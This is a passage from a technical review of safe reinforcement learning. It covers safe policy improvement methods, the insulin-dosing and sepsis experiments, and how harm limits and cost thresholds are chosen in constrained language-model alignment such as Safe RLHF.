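$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1-\delta ,$$

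where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution the algorithm returns and $g$ measures undesirable behaviour. If no solution passes the test, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

The framework can limit harm with or without a baseline. One experiment, on predicting the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams, used an absolute limit: the average prediction errors for men and women could differ by at most 0.05 grade points. For reinforcement learning, however, Thomas and colleagues define $g$ as the expected harm under the new policy minus the expected harm under the initial one. Requiring $g \le 0$ sets a relative limit that allows no increase in expected harm. The user has to be able to recognise harm in a record of what happened, but does not need to know how much harm any policy causes.

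They tested this on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Before a meal, a device called a bolus calculator uses two personal settings to work out a dose from the patient's blood sugar and the meal's carbohydrates. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, while too little leaves blood sugar high. They simulated the patient with software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of pre-clinical animal trials of such treatments.

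The current treatment in this experiment was a range of settings that a physician might propose. Each day, the calculator drew a new pair of settings at random from that range. The algorithm could switch to any of 27 narrower ranges, each a quarter of the size. Its reward penalised both high and low blood sugar, but its constraint covered only low blood sugar, scored by how far and how long levels fell below 108 mg/dL. The experiment set $\delta$ to 0.05. Because the settings were drawn separately each day, each importance weight applied to a single day, and the weights were not multiplied across days.

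In 200 trials, the constrained algorithm never chose a range that worsened the score for low blood sugar. It sometimes changed the treatment after one month of data, and always did with about five months. An algorithm with the same reward but no constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data. It took roughly 75 days of data before the unconstrained algorithm was safe about 95% of the time. The constrained algorithm began to change the treatment frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay.

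However, time spent with high blood sugar rose. For this patient, settings that reduced one problem increased the other, and the constraint did not cover high blood sugar. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, in a smaller set of 32 trials, the algorithm satisfied that constraint too. A relative limit therefore does not protect against harms that nobody chose to measure.

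The reference treatment was also flawed, because the physician's range deliberately included settings that often caused dangerously low blood sugar. The constraint required only that the new range be no worse. Thomas said in a University of Massachusetts Amherst news item that the system must not "make changes that would increase the frequency of hypoglycemia". Clinical targets for low blood sugar, which a later section covers, are absolute and could rule out the starting treatment itself.

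The algorithm compared each patient's new treatment with that patient's old one. The guarantee therefore applied to each patient individually, and good results for some patients could not offset harm to another.

The experiment also depended on the settings varying from day to day. If the patient had used one pair of settings throughout, the log would have contained no information about any other pair. Zero slack is workable here, unlike in online learning, because the log already contains the experiments.

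### Copying the baseline where data are thin

Laroche and colleagues take a different approach, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which builds a model from the log but limits where the new policy may depart from the old one, the baseline. The designer sets a threshold $N_\wedge$. If the log contains a state-action pair (a particular action in a particular situation) fewer than $N_\wedge$ times, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The remaining probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those logged at least $N_\wedge$ times in that situation.

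Suppose the log contains 400 evenings on which a user had three overdue tasks, and the threshold is 50. The table gives invented estimates of the total reward that follows each action.

| Action | Baseline probability | Times in log | Estimated value | Unrestricted choice | SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.50 | 200 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Silent notification | 0.30 | 120 | 1.4 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Notification with sound | 0.15 | 60 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
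| Phone call | 0.05 | 20 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.05 |

An unrestricted learner would always phone, based on data from 20 calls. SPIBB keeps phone calls at the baseline's 5% and uses silent notifications the rest of the time, which raises the estimated average value from 1.225 to 1.455, a gain of 0.23. If users actually hate the calls and a call's true value is −3, the unrestricted policy averages −3, SPIBB 1.18 and the baseline 0.95. SPIBB still gains 0.23 over the baseline because both policies phone equally often, so an error in the estimated value of a call shifts both averages by the same amount.

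In problems with many steps, the cancellation is not exact, and the guarantee takes the form of a bound. Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \bigl(\hat J(\pi) - \hat J(\pi_b)\bigr).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 when the distant future matters. The first term allows for errors in the model, and the second subtracts the improvement the model predicts. Quadrupling the threshold halves the first term but makes the new policy copy more of the old one.

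In simulations, the copying rule was most useful when the existing policy was already good. Laroche and colleagues generated random problems with 50 states and judged safety by the worst 1% of runs. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB methods were safe. When the baseline was poor, unrestricted learning did best on average and was also safe, while SPIBB was too cautious with small logs.

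The rule also copies rare actions that look harmful. If the 20 phone calls had gone badly, SPIBB would still make calls 5% of the time. A variant lets the new policy lower the probability of a poorly sampled action but not raise it, so it could drop the calls. This variant has no proven guarantee, but in most of the tests it was safer and better than the original. Under either rule, the old policy mostly still applies to people in situations that the log rarely covers, which is relevant to the later question of entrenchment.

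### How much data the guarantee needs

The proof of SPIBB is sound, but the bound is very loose. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, worked it out for a simulated boat that earns more the closer it stays to a waterfall without going over. The problem has only 25 states and 5 actions. They asked for a guarantee that the new policy would score at most 8 points below the baseline, with $\delta = 0.05$, and calculated that the log would need about 1.8 million examples of a state-action pair before the policy could change there. (Putting their numbers into the formula gives about 2.1 million. Their figure matches $\delta = 0.95$.)

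Even that guarantee would be weak. The baseline in this test scored 29.5, so the guarantee allows a score as low as 21.5, and a policy that acts at random scores 20.7. When Scholl and colleagues tuned SPIBB for performance instead, the best threshold was 7. At that setting the first term of the bound exceeds 4,000, although no policy can score a total of more than 80 on this task. The theorem therefore does little to explain SPIBB's good safety record in simulations, which comes from the copying rule working well there.

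Scholl and colleagues also found an error in the theory of a popular successor, Soft-SPIBB. Soft-SPIBB replaces the strict threshold with an allowance $\epsilon$ in each state, which lets the new policy depart a lot from the baseline on well-sampled actions and a little on poorly sampled ones. Its safety proof assumed that uncertainty about the next state is never much greater than uncertainty about the current one. This assumption fails, for example, when one state leads at random to $n$ others. Each of those receives only about $1/n$ of the data, so the uncertainty about them is at least $\sqrt{n}$ times as great. In random test problems with a discount factor above 0.6, Scholl and colleagues found no case in which the assumption held throughout.

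Their corrected version also requires the new policy's choice of actions in every state to be at least as good as the baseline's, judged by the total rewards that followed each action in the log. On the boat task, with a million logged steps and a sharper formula for the error, the corrected method averaged 35.4 in its worst 1% of runs, while its guarantee was 21.5. The bounds held in all 10,000 runs, which again suggests that they are much looser than necessary. A third method, DUIPI, had a guarantee of 37.6 and achieved 38.0 with the same amount of data, but its guarantee depends on approximations that may not hold elsewhere.

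### Harm as a separate objective

SPIBB as described so far protects a single total. If harm is one ingredient of that total, a policy can pass by causing more harm and earning enough reward to make up for it. Satija and colleagues therefore require the new policy to be nearly as good as the baseline on each objective separately:

$$\Pr\bigl(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \ \text{ for every objective } k\bigr) > 1-\delta .$$

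Among the policies that satisfy this, the method picks the one with the highest weighted sum of objectives, using weights the user supplies. The limit for each objective is the baseline's own performance as recorded in the log, so the user doesn't have to set thresholds in advance, as a CMDP requires. The user can then try different weights without the risk that a bad choice makes some objective much worse.

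The paper also explains why putting the constraint on the weighted sum fails. Suppose the current assistant finishes 11 tasks and causes 2.0 unwanted interruptions a week, and the user gives a task and an interruption equal weight. The assistant scores 11 − 2 = 9. The pushy rule from earlier finishes 13 tasks and causes 3.0 interruptions, so it scores 10 and passes, although it causes 50% more harm. Counting each interruption as more than 2 tasks would block this rule, but a rule that finishes 17 tasks with the same harm would still pass unless the weight were above 6. Separate constraints reject both rules at any weight, because both cause more interruptions than the current assistant.

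Satija and colleagues built two versions of their method. One, S-OPT, extends Soft-SPIBB and requires that, for each objective in each state, the new policy's choice of actions be no worse than the baseline's according to the model. This is stricter than the overall goal, because the policy cannot make up for slightly more harm in one state with much less in another. The other, H-OPT, uses importance sampling and divides the risk $\delta$ equally among the objectives. It mixes a candidate with the baseline in various proportions and returns the best mixture that passes every test, or the baseline if none does.

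S-OPT's proof relies on the Soft-SPIBB theorem that Scholl and colleagues corrected a year later. S-OPT already had a condition like the one they added, but it takes its estimates from the model, and they could not justify the theorem's error bound for such estimates. The evidence that S-OPT is safe therefore comes mainly from experiments.

The first experiment used 100 randomly generated 10-by-10 grids, in which an agent had to reach the opposite corner quickly while avoiding pits. The baselines ranged from nearly random to nearly optimal, and the logs contained between 10 and 2,000 attempts. A policy failed if it actually took longer than the baseline to reach the goal or spent more time in pits. With $\delta = 0.1$, the failure rate should stay below 10%.

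Both S-OPT and H-OPT stayed below that level for every log size. A learner that only maximised the weighted sum failed often regardless of how much data it had, because more data does not change its objective. A learner with the separate constraints but no allowance for uncertainty failed often with small logs and less often with large ones. As expected, S-OPT failed more often when its $\epsilon$ was larger. With a well-chosen $\epsilon$, it improved on the baseline more than H-OPT did.

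### The sepsis study

Satija and colleagues then applied the method to hospital records of 20,954 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and defined 25 actions, each a combination of doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise.

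The second objective was a penalty of 10 each time a policy chose a treatment that clinicians had used fewer than 10 times in that state. The study therefore penalized departures from common practice but did not directly measure harm from the drugs, such as side effects.

The table gives estimates for the clinicians and for policies trained with two sets of weights. "Separate constraints only" is the learner that ignores uncertainty.

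| Policy | Survival only: survival score | Survival only: rare-treatment cost | Equal weights: survival score | Equal weights: rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.78 | 13.58 | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Unconstrained | 97.68 | 27.64 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| Separate constraints only | 91.62 | 15.18 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| S-OPT | 66.11 | 13.42 | 86.77 | 2.53 |
| H-OPT | 65.95 | 13.37 | 86.37 | 2.58 |

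When survival was the only goal, the unconstrained policy roughly doubled the cost of rare treatments. S-OPT and H-OPT kept it at the clinicians' level but gained almost nothing in survival. H-OPT probably returned the clinicians' policy, because it scored 65.95 in every repetition, which equals a figure the paper gives elsewhere for the clinicians on test data.

With equal weights, every method, including the one with no constraints, beat the clinicians on both objectives. The paper calls this a rare case in which the weights alone were enough. The equal-weights policy also met both of S-OPT's constraints and scored about 20 points higher on survival than the policy trained for survival alone, which shows that S-OPT was more cautious than its constraints required.

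The policies also differed in how often they recommended vasopressors. In 722 of the 750 states, the clinicians' most common choice was to give none. The unconstrained policy trained for survival recommended the drugs in 562 of those states (78%), including a large dose in 295. S-OPT recommended them in 93 (13%) when trained with equal weights and in 134 (19%) when trained only to avoid rare treatments. Both S-OPT policies had objectives that included avoiding rare treatments and the unconstrained policy did not, so the gap reflects the choice of weights as well as the constraints.

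These scores are off-policy estimates, which predict the results of one policy from records of another, so they do not show what would happen to patients. Satija and colleagues warn that the scores do not make the policies ready for use in intensive care. Clinicians may have given vasopressors to patients who looked sicker in ways the records do not capture, and the estimates cannot correct for that. They also depend on the 750 states containing everything relevant about a patient's past. A survival score of 97.68 would mean that almost nobody died, which is more likely to be an error in the estimate than a real improvement in sepsis treatment.

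Penalizing rare treatments has some justification, because estimates for them are the least reliable. But it treats whatever clinicians usually do as harmless and anything unusual as harmful, even if the unusual treatment is better. In this study, usual practice therefore determines both the limit on harm and what counts as harm. Deleting rare treatments from the data can be worse. When Satija and colleagues deleted every treatment used fewer than 100 times in a state, ordinary learning achieved an estimated survival score of only 11.26. Keeping those treatments but penalizing their use gave 86.75.

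### When nobody knows the old policy

SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities to copy the policy, and importance sampling needs them to compute weights. For a human baseline, these probabilities are usually unknown. Hospital records show which drug a doctor gave, but not how likely the doctor was to give another. The old policy's average harm is easier to obtain, since the developer can read it from the log.

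Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the probabilities by counting. If the log shows 30 visits to a state and the old policy waited in 12 of them, the estimated probability of waiting is 0.4. They prove that SPIBB still works with this estimate, but the permitted shortfall grows by

$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

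where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $N$ is the number of separate runs in the log, and the total risk of error rises from $\delta$ to $\delta + 2\delta'$. No choice of threshold removes this term. Without it, a developer could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guarantee relative to that policy.

The extra term can be large. With 50 states, 4 actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, $\delta' = 0.05$ and 10,000 runs, it is about 7 times $R_{\max}$, while the highest possible total is 20 times $R_{\max}$. More runs reduce it. A few very long runs help much less, because the steps within a run depend on each other.

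Simão and colleagues also tested the approach on a simulated helicopter with continuous positions and speeds, which makes exact counting impossible. They estimated the baseline either with a neural network or by counting similar situations. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true baseline's average score, over 1,000 logs of each size.

| Method | Baseline used | 3,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
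|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | True | 92.8% | 99.2% |
| SPIBB | Neural estimate | 58.2% | 97.3% |
| SPIBB | Counting estimate | 51.4% | 93.0% |
| Soft-SPIBB | True | 99.0% | 100% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Neural estimate | 76.0% | 99.6% |
| Soft-SPIBB | Counting estimate | 78.5% | 98.0% |
| Ordinary deep learning | None | 0.1% | 7.6% |

With the larger log, having to estimate the baseline made little difference. With the smaller log, SPIBB with an estimated baseline did worse than the true baseline in nearly half the cases. The estimates were poor imitations of the real policy. With 3,000 steps, the neural copy scored 1.47 on average, compared with 2.27 for the real policy. A new policy can therefore improve on the estimated baseline and still be worse than the system it replaces.

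### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work tries to get useful guarantees from less data and in larger problems. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) keeps the SPIBB rule but uses known structure in the environment to reduce the data it needs. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) combines copying with testing for one-off decisions between two actions. The learner may abstain when it is unsure and leave the decision to the baseline. A test on separate data then checks whether the combined policy beats the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the test wrongly approved a policy at most 5% of the time.

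Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note in *Deep SPI* that existing guarantees mostly cover learning from a fixed log in problems small enough to list every state. They extend the theory to agents that keep collecting data and learn a neural model of their environment. They show that the policy improves steadily if each update stays close enough to the current policy. Each update is therefore compared with the latest policy, whereas the sepsis and insulin studies use a fixed baseline. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, their algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods.

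Similar tests now exist for language models. A model's answers can often be improved without retraining by generating $N$ answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) describes a rule that uses logged data to choose $N$. The rule picks a value above 1 only if the lower confidence bound on the improvement over the original model is positive, and otherwise leaves the model as it is. The paper calls this a "no-harm guarantee", but the guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately for any finite log. "Harm" here means a lower average score, so an answer that hurts someone counts only to the extent that the score reflects it.

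## How are harm limits chosen when AI systems are trained?

In many published training experiments, researchers set the harm limit by measuring what some other policy does, which makes the limit relative to that policy. It looks absolute because it usually appears as a plain number, such as 50 or −4.

### Limits taken from an unconstrained agent

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, trained simulated robots to move quickly under a speed limit, with the robot's speed as the cost. To set the limit, they first trained an agent with no constraint for a million samples and measured its cost. In their main tests, they set the limit at 50% of that figure. They also tested limits of 25%, 50% and 75% to check that their algorithm, FOCOPS, worked at each level. In a separate task, where robots had to circle while staying inside a safe region, they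 used a fixed limit of 50.

The baseline here is an agent that ignores harm. The 50% rule gave a limit of 20.14 for a humanoid robot and 151.99 for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but neither number is based on the speed at which a robot would hurt someone. The rule also gives the highest limits to the robots that go fastest when unconstrained. Outside a simulator, a developer would have to let the unconstrained agent cause harm to find out the limit.

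For testing an algorithm this may not matter much, as long as the results do not depend on the limit. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that they do. They compared three ways of setting the Lagrange multiplier on eight simulated robot tasks, with two cost limits per task and ten training runs per setting:

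- a fixed value, picked from a sweep of 25 values
- gradient ascent, the standard step-by-step adjustment described earlier
- a rule from control engineering (PID), which also reacts directly to the size of the current excess.

The table gives average reward, with average cost in brackets, for two of the tasks. Bold marks the highest reward among the methods that met the limit.

| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient ascent | PID |
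|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | **43.4** (3.9) | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | **46.1** (23.4) |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | **1,683** (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (428.9) | 1,683 (357.8) | **1,713** (347.5) |

The best method changes with the limit in both tasks. Some of the gaps between methods are smaller than the variation between runs, so the exact rankings are uncertain, but reporting results at only one limit could easily favour the wrong method. In another task, where a robot has to reach a goal, no method met the limit of 25 on average.

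Spoor and colleagues explain the changes by plotting the best reward they could reach at each level of cost. The slope of that curve is the shadow price. In the Circle task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above, so cutting the limit from 150 to 100 lowers reward only a little, while cutting it from 20 to 10 lowers it a lot. The Hopper curve is steep, then flat, then steep again above about 300. In theory, the best achievable reward is a concave function of the budget, so the second steep stretch probably comes from imperfect training or from smoothing the curve.

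They note that people often set cost limits arbitrarily and recommend using two or three limits for each task, with at least one on a steep part of the curve and one on a flatter part. This is good advice for comparing algorithms, but a shadow price cannot determine how much harm to allow.

Their results also give a reason to train with a stricter limit than the one that matters, because a method can meet the limit on average while individual runs exceed it. In the HalfCheetah task with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier had an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428 across runs.

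### Safe RLHF: a limit on a learned score

A robot's speed is easy to measure, but the harm in a chatbot's answer is not. Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a score for it from human judgements. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The method starts from a reference model, a language model already trained to follow instructions, and has three stages:

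1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the more helpful one. A reward model $r(x,y)$ learns to score answer $y$ to prompt $x$ so that the preferred answers score higher.
2. People also pick the more harmful answer in each pair. A cost model $c(x,y)$ learns from these choices.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau .$$

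The term with $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\tau$ is the harm budget. This is a CMDP in which the whole answer is a single decision, and the usual Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit.

A later variant, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a Seldonian high-confidence guarantee. After training, it tests the model's safety by computing an upper confidence bound on the model's cost from held-out data. This protects against an unlucky sample of answers, but it cannot correct a cost model that gives harmful answers low scores, and someone still has to supply $\tau$.

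Choosing $\tau$ is difficult because the cost model has no natural zero. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, set out the standard assumption about the comparisons:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ judged more harmful than } y_2) = \sigma\bigl(c(x,y_1) - c(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The comparisons depend only on the difference between the two costs, so adding 100 to every cost would fit them equally well. But no answer could then meet a limit of 0. Since people compare only answers to the same prompt, the zero point can even be set arbitrarily for each prompt.

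Asking people a second question, whether a single answer is safe or unsafe, solves this. If the chance of an "unsafe" label is $\sigma(c(x,y))$, then an answer that half of them would call unsafe has a cost of 0, and an answer that 20 out of 100 people call unsafe has a cost of $\log(0.2/0.8) \approx -1.4$. Du and colleagues use such labels to estimate costs.

Even with a meaningful zero, a limit on average harm can let many mild answers offset a few very harmful ones. Du and colleagues first state a stricter rule, under which every answer must have a harm score of at most 0, then relax it to the average because the strict rule is too hard to train for. They choose the threshold of 0 "for simplicity". In most of their experiments, they set the multiplier by hand to 1, 2, 3 or 4 instead of enforcing the threshold.

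### Fitting the limit to the starting model

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) shows how closely a threshold can depend on the model being trained. The paper applies the Safe RLHF constraint without retraining the language model. For each prompt, the reference model generates 20 answers, and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. Chittepu and colleagues find $\lambda$ using 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. Expected cost falls steadily as $\lambda$ rises, so a simple search finds the $\lambda$ at which expected cost equals $\tau$.

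The paper sets the cost limit $\tau$ at −4 for a Llama model and 0.8 for a Qwen model, each with about 3 billion parameters. According to the paper, the Llama model already has a low expected cost after instruction training, so a strict limit suits it, while the Qwen model needs a more permissive one. In effect, both limits are relative to the starting model, although the paper gives no formula for deriving $\tau$ from the model's cost.

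To show that the choice is not arbitrary, Chittepu and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on the Llama model:

| Limit τ | Expected cost | Unused budget | Multiplier λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | −3.503 | 1.503 | 0 |
| −3.00 | −3.503 | 0.503 | 0 |
| −3.50 | −3.641 | 0.141 | 0.066 |
| −3.75 | −3.887 | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| −4.00 | −4.131 | 0.131 | 0.605 |
| −4.25 | −4.376 | 0.126 | 1.662 |
| −4.50 | −4.519 | 0.019 | 17.373 |
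| −5.00 | infeasible | – | – |

With no penalty for harm, picking the most helpful of the 20 answers gives an expected harm score of −3.503, where lower is less harmful. Limits of −2 and −3 therefore have no effect, and the multiplier on the penalty is zero. Limits below about −3.5 force the system to give up some helpfulness. At −4 it loses about 0.6 points of reward for each further point of harm avoided, and at −4.5 it loses more than 17. By that point it is picking nearly the least harmful of the 20 answers whatever their quality, and even this does not meet a limit of −5.

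A small part of the budget goes unused in the middle rows, probably because Chittepu and colleagues deliberately chose a cautious multiplier. They recalculated it on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and used a value near the top of the resulting range. This would also explain why the multiplier is slightly above zero at −3.5, a limit the system would just meet without any penalty.

For this model, the limits that both make a difference and can be met span little more than one point. The sweep shows that the method can meet any limit in that range, so it gives no reason to choose −4 over −3.75 or −4.25. The lower end of the range depends on the method, because the system can only choose among answers that the original model writes. Retraining the model could make lower limits achievable.

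GPT-4o-mini, used as an independent judge, gave the answers about the same ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness whether the multiplier set no penalty, the calibrated penalty or a much larger one. A separate pair of publicly available reward and cost models showed a large difference. Chittepu and colleagues trust that pair more because GPT-4o-mini's two ratings were strongly correlated (0.73, against 0.13 for the pair), which suggests that it was mostly rating overall quality. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much a half-point change in cost would matter to a user.

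### Are −4 and 0.8 on the same scale?

The thresholds for the Qwen and Llama models can be compared only if the same cost model scored both. The July paper never states that this was the case, and it describes training the cost model from comparisons alone, which leaves the zero of its scale arbitrary. If each language model had its own cost model, the 4.8-point gap between the thresholds could simply be a difference between the two zeros, and would not show that the Qwen model was allowed to cause more harm.

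This problem arises in two papers from the same group. In March 2026, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Safe RLHF and set $\tau$ at −10. In July they used the same method, base model and two datasets, but set $\tau$ at 0.8. The starting model's expected cost in March was about 0, so a limit of 0.8 on that scale would have allowed a higher expected cost than the starting model already had. Either the scale or the intended level of safety changed, and the thresholds alone are not enough to tell which.

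In theory, the unit of the scale does have a meaning. Under the formula above, people should judge an answer that scores 1 point higher to be more harmful 73% of the time. At a gap of 10 points, they should disagree with the cost model's ranking only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Human judgements are never that consistent, so differences of this size are mostly the model's extrapolation.

### Requiring an improvement on the reference model

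The March paper introduced the dominance constraint described earlier, which counts only the improvements on the reference model's cost distribution. If $Q_\pi(q)$ is the cost that a fraction $q$ of policy $\pi$'s answers do not exceed, the constraint is

$$G = \int_0^1 \bigl(Q_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(q) - Q_{\pi}(q)\bigr)_+ \, dq \;\ge\; \kappa ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero. Chittepu and colleagues set $\kappa = 10$, so the starting model itself fails the test. In the terms of the earlier sections, the slack is negative. The developer can no longer be sure that a solution exists, because falling back on the baseline does not satisfy the limit.

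To compare their method, RAD, fairly with Safe RLHF, they converted $\kappa$ into a limit on the average. Let $W$ be the sum of the gaps where the new model does worse. The average cost then changes by exactly $W - G$:

$$\mathbb{E}[c_\pi] = \mathbb{E}[c_{\mathrm{ref}}] - G + W .$$

If nothing gets worse, $W = 0$ and the average falls by at least 10. The reference model's average was about 0, so $\tau = -10$.

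The conversion fails when $W$ is above zero. Suppose a new model lowers the costs in the mildest 90% of the distribution by 12 points and raises those in the worst 10% by 50. Then $G = 0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which satisfies the constraint even though the worst answers have become much worse. Because $W = 0.1 \times 50 = 5$, the average cost falls by $10.8 - 5 = 5.8$, so the model would fail Safe RLHF's limit of −10.

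This holds in general. Since $W$ is never negative, $G$ is at least as large as the fall in the average, so any model that meets the limit on the average also meets the unweighted dominance constraint that replaces it. Any extra protection against severe harm therefore has to come from the weighted versions, which give more weight to the severe end of the distribution, or from the way the training algorithm approaches the constraint.

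The results are consistent with this interpretation. The table shows the share of answers that the cost model classed as safe, and the results on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. On HarmBench, GPT-4o-mini judged which of two models gave the less harmful answer. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model | Safe answers | Less harmful than Safe RLHF | Tie | More harmful |
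|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | 11.5% | 20.4% | 68.1% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 22.2% | 39.8% |
| RAD, around the 90th percentile only | 88% | 39.6% | 28.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, worst tenth only | 97% | 28.6% | 46.5% | 24.9% |
| RAD, linear weights | 94% | 34.2% | 37.0% | 28.9% |
| RAD, Wang weights | 96% | 24.7% | 49.7% | 25.5% |
| RAD, power weights | 96% | 30.4% | 48.9% | 20.7% |
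| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28.0% | 52.2% | 19.9% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF. The version that counted only the worst tenth had the highest share of safe answers but was less helpful than Safe RLHF according to the reward model. On HarmBench, power weights had the clearest advantage, while several of the other differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The shares of safe answers should be read with some caution, because the cost model used to train each system also graded it.

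### Absolute budgets and a biased scorer

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, November 2026) avoids the arbitrary scale by setting limits on rates. Han trains a small model that answers questions about images. At most 10% of its answers to harmful requests may give real help, and it may refuse at most 10% of harmless requests. These limits are easy to understand and are not defined relative to a baseline. Han argues that operators think in such rates, but does not explain why the limits should be 10%.

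Training requires an automatic scorer to estimate the two rates. For each answer the scorer gives a probability, for example that the answer is a refusal, and the average of these probabilities serves as the estimated rate. Most scorers come with evidence that they rank answers well, which does not guarantee that their average is right. Suppose the true rate is $h$ and the scorer's average is $h + b$. The multiplier responds to the scorer's average and not to the true rate, so it can settle at a positive value only when that average equals the limit $\varepsilon$:

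$$h + b = \varepsilon, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h = \varepsilon - b .$$

The training therefore enforces a limit of $\varepsilon - b$. If no policy can meet this limit, the multiplier rises until it reaches the developer's cap. If the policy is already below $\varepsilon - b$, the multiplier falls to zero and the limit has no effect.

Both failures occurred in the experiments. One scorer, an open model with 4 billion parameters that Han used without further training, estimated the refusal rate at 18% when the labelled rate was 2%. With $b = 0.16$, a limit of 10% becomes −6%, which is impossible to meet. The refusal multiplier rose to 2.8 even though the model being trained refused only 2% of harmless requests. The resulting pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm.

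Han also distorted the probabilities from another scorer, Jev, without changing their order. Raising each probability $p$ to the power 0.3 made them all larger, and both multipliers rose to their cap of 10 in every run. Cubing the probabilities instead made them smaller, and the limit became inactive. Harm on test prompts was then 12.2%, no lower than without a limit.

Han corrects for this by labeling a few hundred answers from training and fitting a curve that converts the scorer's probabilities into accurate rates. With 200 labels per question, the open scorer's bias fell to about 0.01. The table gives averages over three runs on 1,037 adversarial prompts and 100 harmless ones that the model had not seen in training.

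| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| 10% limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| 10% limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected limits roughly halved harm but led to a few more refusals. Simply telling the original model to decline harmful requests reduced harm to 5.0%, which would have satisfied a limit on harm alone, but the model then refused 25% of harmless requests.

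These runs also needed a change to the learning algorithm, GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and normally divides their scores by the spread of those scores. On a harmful prompt the score is $1 - (1+\lambda)p$, so raising the multiplier $\lambda$ increases the differences between scores and their spread by the same factor, and dividing by the spread cancels the increase. With standard GRPO and corrected scores, the multiplier rose but harm was 10.2%, no better than without limits.

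Even an absolute harm rate depends on the prompts used to measure it. In the table, the model trained without limits already has a harm rate below 10%. The limits still had an effect because they applied to the training prompts, which Han had selected for difficulty, meaning that the original model sometimes answered them harmfully and sometimes didn't. On HADES, a separate set of attacks that hide the harmful request in an image, the harm rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, which is still above 10%.

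The measured rate also depends on who judges the answers. For one run with corrected scores, the main judge, which read only text, classified 7.1% of answers as harmful. A judge that also saw the images classified 12.6% as harmful, and an estimate based on one human annotator's labels was 8.2%. The model therefore meets the limit according to the text-only judge and the human-based estimate, but exceeds it according to the judge that saw the images.

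### When a relative limit cancels the error

The same algebra shows an advantage of relative limits that none of these papers discusses. Let $C(\pi)$ be a policy's true average harm and $b(\pi)$ the scorer's error for that policy, so that the scorer reports $C(\pi) + b(\pi)$. With an absolute limit $A$, the condition on true harm is $C(\pi) \le A - b(\pi)$, as in Han's result. With an additive limit relative to a baseline $\pi_b$, scored by the same scorer, the condition becomes

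$$C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_b) + \zeta + \bigl[\,b(\pi_b) - b(\pi)\,\bigr].$$

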